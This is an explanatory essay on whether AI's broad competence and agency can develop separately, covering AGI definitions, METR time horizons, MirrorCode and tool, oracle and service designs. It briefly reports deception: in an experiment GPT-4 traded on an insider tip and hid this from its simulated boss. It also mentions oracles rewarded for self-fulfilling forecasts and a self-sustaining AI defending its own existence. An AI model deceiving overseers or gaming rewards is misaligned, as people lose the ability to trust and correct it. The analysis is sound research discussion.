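# Can Broad Competence and Agency in AI Be Developed Separately, and What Would That Mean for Timelines?

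## What broad competence, agency and volition mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across most cognitive work. Several companies want to build it and many forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, but the term covers at least two abilities. Broad competence is performing at or above the level of skilled people on tasks from many unrelated fields, regardless of who sets and supervises the tasks. Agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, choosing actions, noticing errors and changing plan without step-by-step instructions. Some forecasters think AI could reach broad competence well before it acquires much agency. Others think the two cannot develop separately, or can do so only briefly. The disagreement affects both when people should expect AGI and what it would be like.

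*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, on ten cognitive abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them. Suppose someone asks such a system to organise a conference over the course of a month. It can draft the venue contract and answer the caterer's question about food law, but each morning it has no memory of what the venue agreed to the day before unless somebody pastes in the record. Developers get round this by feeding a model long transcripts of its earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and breaks down once a task builds up days or weeks of context. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so its scores are an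 illustration and a poor guide to the current state of the art.

### Two ways to define broad competence

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a scale for competence that rates a system on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well the system does a given task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

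On the performance axis, an Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as Superhuman Narrow AI because it predicts protein structures better than any scientist but does only that task. They classed the ChatGPT of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because the rating depends on what a system can do over most tasks. ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but handled most other tasks, including mathematics, at the Emerging level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the systems of about 2024 were still Emerging on this scale. Broad competence begins at the next level, Competent AGI.

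Agency appears on neither axis. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice people make when they deploy a system, and rate it on a separate six-level scale that runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems "unlock" higher levels of autonomy but don't require people to use them, so people might build an AGI and "choose not to deploy it autonomously".

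*Levels of AGI* doesn't separate competence from agency as cleanly as it seems to, though, because it leaves open which tasks make up the test. It does require metacognitive skills, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask a person for help. But a Competent AGI would need agency if the test included running a project for a month, and probably wouldn't if every task took an hour. The paper suggests longer tasks when it describes the Competent level as probably the best fit for a threshold proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, under which an AI would get $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. It is hard to see how a system could do that without agency.

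Hendrycks and colleagues instead define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test results. Besides the four abilities in the GPT-5 example, the list has on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, retrieval from long-term memory, vision, hearing and speed. Each of the ten abilities counts for a tenth of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned only 28 of the 70 points outside its three strongest abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading too much into the total, since a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and still be crippled by what they call amnesia.

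Agency has a small place in this scheme. Planning is one of five skills within on-the-spot reasoning, and it requires only devising a sequence of actions, not carrying them out. Hendrycks and colleagues have separate names for more independent systems. Self-Sustaining AI could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence, and Recursive AI could do all of AI research and development without people. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether performing well in response to prompts is enough to count as AGI. A system with full marks would have durable memory, planning and the ability to adapt to feedback, which are most of the parts that a month-long project calls for, but we could not tell from the score whether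 those parts add up to agency.

### Three things that people call agency

The word "agent" is defined even less consistently than "AGI". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) date the inconsistent usage to the 1970s, when computer scientists first took up the term, and find that the leading companies still differ. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Neither description distinguishes between skill at long tasks, permission to act unsupervised, and having goals of one's own.

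Agency, as defined above, refers only to skill at long tasks. Autonomy is how much people permit a system to do without their approval. It is a fact about deployment, so an operator can change it in a minute without altering the system. Volition means originating one's own goals rather than pursuing goals that someone else has set.

Broad competence, agency and volition can each occur without the other two. A chess engine such as Stockfish works towards checkmate over dozens of moves and changes its plan after every reply, so it has agency, though only within chess. Its programmers chose the goal, and when a player uses it for analysis, the player decides whether to make the move. A bacterium has something like volition, because it swims towards sugar although nobody assigned it the task, but one could object that natural selection supplied the goal. The bacterium has no plan to revise, and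 the idea of permission doesn't apply to it.

The remaining case is autonomy alone. A bare text predictor only continues whatever passage it receives, but a careless company could connect one to its email account and let it answer customers with nobody checking. The predictor would then have considerable autonomy but no skill at long tasks and no goal of its own. Without the email connection, it would lack autonomy too, however much law and chemistry it had learned, so the bare text predictor is the clearest example of competence by itself.

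Agency and autonomy are the two terms people most often mix up, because a system usually gets more freedom as it gets better. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents, one of which separates technical autonomy from decisional autonomy. A coding agent that works through the night on its own has plenty of agency but very little authority if a programmer decides in the morning whether to accept the change.

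Volition is harder to identify, because a system that pursues an assigned goal cleverly can look just like one with a goal of its own. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager at a simulated firm. The model traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its fictional boss, though nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov replies that the prompt had still supplied the role and the objective, and he compares the model to a person reading from a misleading script. That seems right about this experiment, since giving a character an objective does not make it the model's own. But he also counts goals that come from training as supplied from outside. That standard is so strict that it is unclear what any trained system could do to show volition, and people also get many of their goals from outside,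 through upbringing and evolution.

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, looks for volition in behaviour instead, by asking whether a system does anything once every prompt, schedule and outside event is removed. He rated six products from 0 to 5, once for their conduct during a task and once while idle. Three agents built for long tasks scored between 2.29 and 2.43 while working. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fell from 2.29 to 0.57 when idle, and anything the three did between tasks came from schedules their users had configured. Presgraves concludes that time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, do not measure whether a system starts work unasked.

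The distinction is useful, but the ratings are weak evidence. Presgraves was the only rater, he scored five of the products from documentation and other public evidence, and the one system that stayed active without triggers was Airi, a companion program he built. His rules also give credit to a program that wakes a model at intervals, as long as the model's internal state determines what happens next. A developer can add such a timer without changing the underlying model.

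### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that current AI already has agency but lacks intelligence, a well-known view that seems to reverse the question. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that language models process text with extraordinary success but have no understanding or cognitive ability, and so represent a "decoupling of agency and intelligence". On this view, we should not infer from a chess program's win that it understands chess.

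Most of the conflict with the idea of competence without agency comes from differing definitions. Under the criteria that Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004, as described in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025), an agent interacts with its environment, operates without direct outside control, and adapts based on past interactions. It does not need goals. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, start its own interactions with them, and act under some norm or goal. A bacterium meets these requirements fairly easily, but a chatbot that waits for a question has a much weaker claim to agency. Floridi also uses "intelligence" to mean something like understanding, whereas broad competence is about results. The same chatbot can therefore be an unintelligent agent in his terms and a broadly competent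 system with little agency in the terms defined above.

There is also a substantive disagreement. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier (2023) denies that the models lack intelligence and doubts that they count as agents at all. She wants AI researchers to use "agent" more narrowly, as philosophers of mind and action do. Forecasts don't depend on resolving this disagreement, because forecasters need to know what a system will be able to do, such as run a conference well, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

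### Definitions of AGI with and without autonomy

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition would require agency even without the words "highly autonomous", because so much paid work consists of long, loosely specified projects. If "autonomous" refers to ability, it repeats what the rest of the definition already requires. If it refers to permission, a company could delay the arrival of AGI just by keeping a person in charge of every decision. Morris and colleagues similarly object that economic value implies deployment, which legal or ethical obstacles can block for reasons unrelated to what a system can do. They match OpenAI's threshold to their Virtuoso level, two steps above Competent. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's AGI mission in *Our principles*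 (Altman, 2026) without defining AGI.

Many other definitions of AGI leave autonomy out. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Gary Marcus's definition, one of several listed in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's but does not mention acting unsupervised. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on Levels of AGI with a taxonomy of the human cognition that an AGI should match. Presgraves objects that a system could have every faculty on such a list and never use one unprompted. By contrast, the physicist Anthony Aguirre makes autonomy one of three ingredients of AGI, alongside generality and intelligence.

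The choice of definition greatly affects when AGI is said to arrive. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models of the day were already AGIs, on the ground that generality is what matters. The same year, Morris and colleagues placed the same models at the lowest level of general AI. By the Charter's standard, the models were far from AGI.

### Timelines, training and three questions

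A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist, usually given as a probability for each year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it will exist. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2070 has a median of 2036, but that number alone doesn't show the long tail of later dates. Two people's medians are comparable only if they have the same kind of system in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition implies that AGI already exists, while the Charter's requires agency that AI doesn't yet have.

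Arguments about timelines often refer to two training methods, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well, it has to learn some chemistry, and the collection covers nearly every subject, so the model gains broad competence. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward or a penalty, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well. This gives it practice at choosing actions and dealing with their results. Wissuchek and Zschech note that people still set the goals in reinforcement learning, so in principle the method can build agency without volition.

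The dispute over separate development contains three questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

Competence and agency seem to be distinct concepts, since the chess engine and the text predictor each have one without the other. Not everyone accepts the distinction. Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence scores a system by how well it achieves goals across many environments, which makes goal pursuit part of intelligence.

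Even if broad competence and agency are distinct concepts, developers may not be able to build one before the other. Height and weight are also distinct concepts, yet children gain both together. Whether developers can separate competence from agency depends on what each training method produces, what it costs, and how much the skills that make a system good at short expert tasks overlap with those it needs for long projects.

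If competence does come before agency, timelines also depend on how long the gap lasts. It could close within a year or two, because customers will pay for systems that finish whole projects, or because a highly competent model speeds up the research on agency. A forecaster who expects that has nearly the same date for a Charter-style AGI as one who thinks the two abilities are inseparable. A forecaster who expects the gap to last twenty years has a very different date, and also expects people to spend those years with highly capable systems that still depend on someone else to run the project.

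## How language models became broadly competent before they could carry out long tasks

Language models could answer questions about law and chemistry years before they could finish an afternoon's project, largely because developers applied pretraining first and reinforcement learning on long tasks later. Pretraining gave the models broad competence, and much of their agency came from the later training.

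### What next-word prediction teaches

Pretraining starts with a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.61 when p is 1%. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

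Knowledge about the world lowers a language model's prediction error. For example, a case report might describe a patient who takes a blood thinner and needs an operation, then begin the next sentence with "The surgeon asked her to". A model that knows something about bleeding will predict the next words better than one that knows only English grammar.

But this objective doesn't specify any state of the world for the model to bring about. The passage is already written, so a bad guess about what the surgeon says raises the penalty but doesn't change the text. The model then reads the true next token and guesses again. Unlike a chess engine, whose moves change the board it faces next, a model in pretraining never acts, sees the result and tries something else.

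A predictor can still imitate agents, because people pursuing goals wrote much of its training text. Predicting an email from someone haggling over a used car is easier if the model tracks the price the writer wants. The pseudonymous writer janus generalized this point in a 2022 essay, *Simulators*, which compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to the objects those laws govern. Given a transcript of the haggling, one model will write both parts, arguing for a low price on one line and a high price on the next. In janus's view, these goals belong to the buyer and the seller, not to the model.

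The simulators view is an interpretation, and it fits a purely pretrained model better than a commercial chatbot. Companies turn pretrained models into assistants by training them further on example conversations and on people's ratings of their replies. The resulting model plays one character nearly all the time, which makes it hard to separate the character's aims from the model's. Training on ratings is a form of reinforcement learning, but early chatbots were usually rewarded after a single reply, so the training improved their replies but gave them very little practice at persisting with a task.

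### Why long tasks failed

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time. The chance of success falls to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

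Someone asking one question at a time would hardly notice the difference between those two systems, since both nearly always answer correctly, but on a long project one is ten times as capable as the other. This is how a model could do well in exams and still be very bad at organising a conference.

The formula underestimates success because it doesn't account for correcting mistakes, and people correct most of theirs. If a system catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, a 1% error rate has the same effect as a 0.1% rate, and success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

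Early language models were bad at noticing their own errors, partly because of how pretraining works. In pretraining, a model predicts what comes next from real text, never from its own earlier predictions. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own output, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. If the model makes a false assumption at step 12 of a task, that assumption is part of the text it continues at step 13, and the most likely continuation often accepts it.

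In 2023 many programmers tried to get these models to carry out long tasks anyway. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, an open-source program that put the model in a loop. A user typed in a few goals, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. AutoGPT asked GPT-4 for the next action, carried it out by searching the web or saving a file, pasted the result into the next prompt and asked again. Within weeks it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The loop gave GPT-4 more autonomy than it had in a chat window but did not make it more skilled. AutoGPT often repeated searches, lost track of what it had finished, or kept dividing the job into smaller jobs without doing any of them.

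### How developers added agency

OpenAI expected agency to come after competence. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a scale with five levels: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, agents that can act for a user over several days, innovators that help to invent things, and organisations that can do the work of a whole company. OpenAI placed itself on the first level, close to the second. The scale was a plan, so it shows only the order in which OpenAI expected to be able to build these systems.

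Turning a reasoner into an agent took several additions. A tool lets the model affect something outside the conversation. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a search function and a query. Ordinary software then runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads. Software called a scaffold repeats this cycle until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. The model still produces one token at a time, but the text it reads now includes the real results of its earlier requests.

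Memory is more awkward, because the model's internal numbers normally stay the same while it works. Anything it needs to remember has to be in the text in front of it, so scaffolds have the model keep notes in files and summarise old steps when the record grows too long. Notes can preserve a caterer's answer from Monday to Thursday, but they seem much less good at turning experience into skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested this by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from their earlier games.

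AutoGPT already had a loop, tools and a crude memory, so these additions can't explain most of what changed afterwards. The model itself had to get better at acting, and the most likely source of that improvement is reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. A developer might give the model a software project with a bug and score its work with hidden tests. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands for perhaps fifty steps before the tests are run. Over many attempts, habits such as rereading an error message or checking a fix before stopping tend to raise the score, so training makes them more common. The model also learns to respond to the consequences of its own mistakes, which it had no reason to do in pretraining. But it gets only one score for all fifty steps, so it learns little from each attempt relative to the computing used, and training on long tasks takes a lot of computing.

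Reinforcement learning also requires a way to check the model's work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up. Companies had also prioritized these subjects, so the pattern isn't proof, but it does suggest that agency grew fastest where answers were easiest to check.

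### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements of agency in language models come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Software scores the results, and people review runs in which the model may have cheated.

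METR then fits a curve to the results that can be written as P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the time a task takes a human, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two hours, because METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who knew it would need less time.

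| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update that measured models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes largely explains AutoGPT's poor results, since its users were asking for work that takes a person hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper in which METR introduced the metric, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, the two quantities that determine how much errors compound.

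The individual estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the fix lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours. The values for the three older models predate the fix. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the earlier set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one.

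The success rate matters more than either. That first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14 and a half hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%, which is the more relevant figure for a customer who needs work to be right four times in five. If failures came from small random slips at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon, since ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) is 3.1, but the actual ratio was about fourteen. METR's results for GPT-5 may help explain why. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures thus come from tasks that contain something the model cannot do at all, and fewer slips per step would not help with those.

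### How fast the horizons have grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about seventeen.

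*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base, and could not keep up that pace once it took up a sizable share of their computing.

Two re-analyses test how reliable the trend is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than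 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are the same height on METR's logarithmic chart, so some of the early progress after GPT-4 was easier than the chart suggests.

The longest time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used for Claude Mythos Preview. Only 31 tasks in that set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. Once a model completes most of the tasks, there is almost no data near the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%, so a few results can change that length a lot. A METR researcher, replying to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, explained that long tasks are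 hard to make and that money alone doesn't solve the problem.

METR published a longer and more open-ended set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared on these tasks. However, most of the human times for these tasks are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task to have their time measured.

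The update also included work that software cannot grade. METR asked models to design an evaluation that its own researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the designs good enough. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few such tasks to show a trend.

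### Weeks of work on one program

Epoch AI and METR built a separate test, MirrorCode, for projects that would take a person weeks or months. The model can run an existing program but cannot see its source code, and it has to write a new program that behaves identically. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, from simple Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography software. The model has no internet access, and hidden tests compare its program's output with the original's.

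Most coding benchmarks stop a model after a few dollars' worth of computing, but MirrorCode lets it continue. One model worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* notes that every model failed the most complex tasks. The clearest success was Claude Opus 4.7's reconstruction of gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, and its best version passed all but one of 2,001 tests.

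Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score in mid-2026, at 56%. The benchmark's developers, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

The original programs' code is public, so the models may have seen some of it in pretraining. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they had apparently memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

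It is harder to say how far MirrorCode's results extend to other projects. Whenever the model is unsure, it can run the original program and compare the output with its own, so it can detect almost every mistake immediately. That makes MirrorCode a very favourable setting for a long task, whereas a task such as organising a conference has no reference copy to check against. The METR researcher who defended the time horizons also conceded that MirrorCode's tasks were less representative than the ones in METR's main set.

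Results from ordinary work are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often coding agents complete the company's researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

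These rates are far below what METR's horizons would suggest, since by March the best models had horizons of at least 12 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam estimated the horizon on real research work at 80% success as about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of the six models in an Epoch AI test met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

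Part of the gap arises because OpenAI and METR measure task length by how long different people take. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code can do in minutes what takes METR's contractors an hour, so a "two-hour task" at OpenAI is a bigger job than one at METR. METR has also found that models score much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software runs tests on it. OpenAI's success rates may also be flawed, because staff could have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. Even so, the rates on real work at least doubled in seven months. This supports METR's finding of rapid growth, though the rates cast doubt on the absolute task lengths.

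### What people still supply

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days, and added that "people still set our research priorities". In its November update, it described people as "still central" to AI development. According to a Russian news report on that update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said that the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the core ideas. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with suggesting important ideas.

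METR spent nearly three months studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from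 less than 1% in February.

In these accounts, people still choose which experiments to run. That choice is a matter of agency rather than volition, because a company that wants a better model has already supplied the goal. People could be making the choice because companies won't delegate it, which would be a limit on autonomy, or because the models do it badly. METR's evaluation-design task suggests that ability is at least part of the reason, since the models were allowed to choose a design and still produced nothing METR could use. OpenAI's staff likewise rated themselves better than the models at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher agreed that he was the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

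## Proposals for highly capable AI that pursues no goals

Several researchers want people to keep setting goals and making decisions even after AI could do both. They have proposed systems that would match or exceed human experts without pursuing goals, and all their designs assume that developers can separate competence from agency. Some only stop a system from acting on its conclusions, while others try to keep goals from forming during training.

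### Tools and oracles

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and therefore dangerous. Karnofsky described an agent as software that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the result, along with the alternatives and their likely consequences. For example, Google Maps works out the fastest route, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

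A tool in this sense lacks autonomy because a person takes every action, but it already does part of an agent's work by searching for the plan that best achieves a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that most of the difficulty lay in producing Karnofsky's readable summary. A driver can quickly see whether a route is sensible, but someone reading a plan for a new drug can't check its thousands of effects, so the software has to work out which ones the reader would care about.

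An oracle is an AI system that its developers allow only to answer questions. Its answers can still change the world once somebody reads them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, describes an oracle as an agent whose actions consist of text. Suppose developers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, and it forecasts that a bank will fail on Friday. Depositors read this and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The oracle earns its reward even though its forecast caused the failure, so training can favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

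In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove this incentive. The software occasionally, at random, hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only hidden answers count towards the reward. A hidden answer can't frighten depositors, so the oracle is rewarded only for forecasting skill. The method works only for questions whose true answers come out later anyway.

However, anyone can turn an oracle into an agent with a scaffold like AutoGPT's, which repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out each answer. The combined system pursues a goal through many steps, although the oracle still only answers questions. The system has no volition, since the user supplied the goal.

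As AutoGPT's failures showed, such a loop doesn't supply skill, so the objection's strength depends on how well the oracle can answer "what next?" after earlier steps have gone wrong. A system that had learned only from exam questions might be bad at this. But skilled people know how to choose the next step of a project, so an oracle that matched them in nearly every field would probably be good at it too, and a few lines of code would then make it a strong agent. People would have a motive to write those lines if the essayist Gwern Branwen is right that tools lose to agents in competition.

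### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that people who fear superintelligent agents picture AI as a single mind, whereas companies produce AI through research and development, as systems that perform tasks. He called his alternative comprehensive AI services. Each service takes in a task, uses limited time and computing, and delivers a result. A translation service, for example, returns a document in another language and has no goal for what the reader does with it.

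As developers automate more tasks, the services together cover more of what people can do, eventually including the development of new services. Drexler argued that the collection could then do whatever a general agent could, though no single service would be a general agent. If someone were organising a conference, one service would list venues within the budget, another would draft the contract and a third would check it against the law. Each would stop when it had delivered its result. Only the human organiser would pursue the goal of a good conference from beginning to end.

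Drexler also separated learning from competence. An AI company can gather data from millions of uses, train a new version elsewhere, and release one that learns nothing while it works. A translation system might need broad knowledge of the world to translate well and still do nothing except translate. People learn a job by doing it, so we tend to assume that a very capable system must also keep learning and adapting in pursuit of its own ends.

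Drexler's account of automated research follows the same pattern. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing a change to a training method, writing the code, running the experiment and comparing the results, and a company can automate each one separately. The resulting systems help to build better versions of themselves and each other, so progress speeds up. The improvement is spread across many tools and methods, and no single system has to rewrite itself or want to become more capable. Drexler thought this was the most direct route to explosive growth in AI capability. If he is right, AI services would already be very powerful by the time anybody built a self-improving agent.

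AI research in 2026 partly fits Drexler's description, since Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI that assists people. His picture of specialised services fits less well, because one general model now writes code, translates and reads contracts. Bounded tasks have also grown longer. The model that spent 19 days on a single MirrorCode program had a budget and a defined result, so it counts as a bounded service, but it also showed a good deal of agency.

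Someone or something also has to coordinate the services. When the venue cancels, the caterer's contract no longer makes sense and the plan has to change. If a person has to notice this and change the plan, the services together can work no faster than that person, but a service that does it has agency. In Drexler's account, several systems could share the planning, with some proposing plans, others criticising them, and people choosing among the results. This keeps any one system from pursuing the goal from start to finish, but it depends on people having time to choose.

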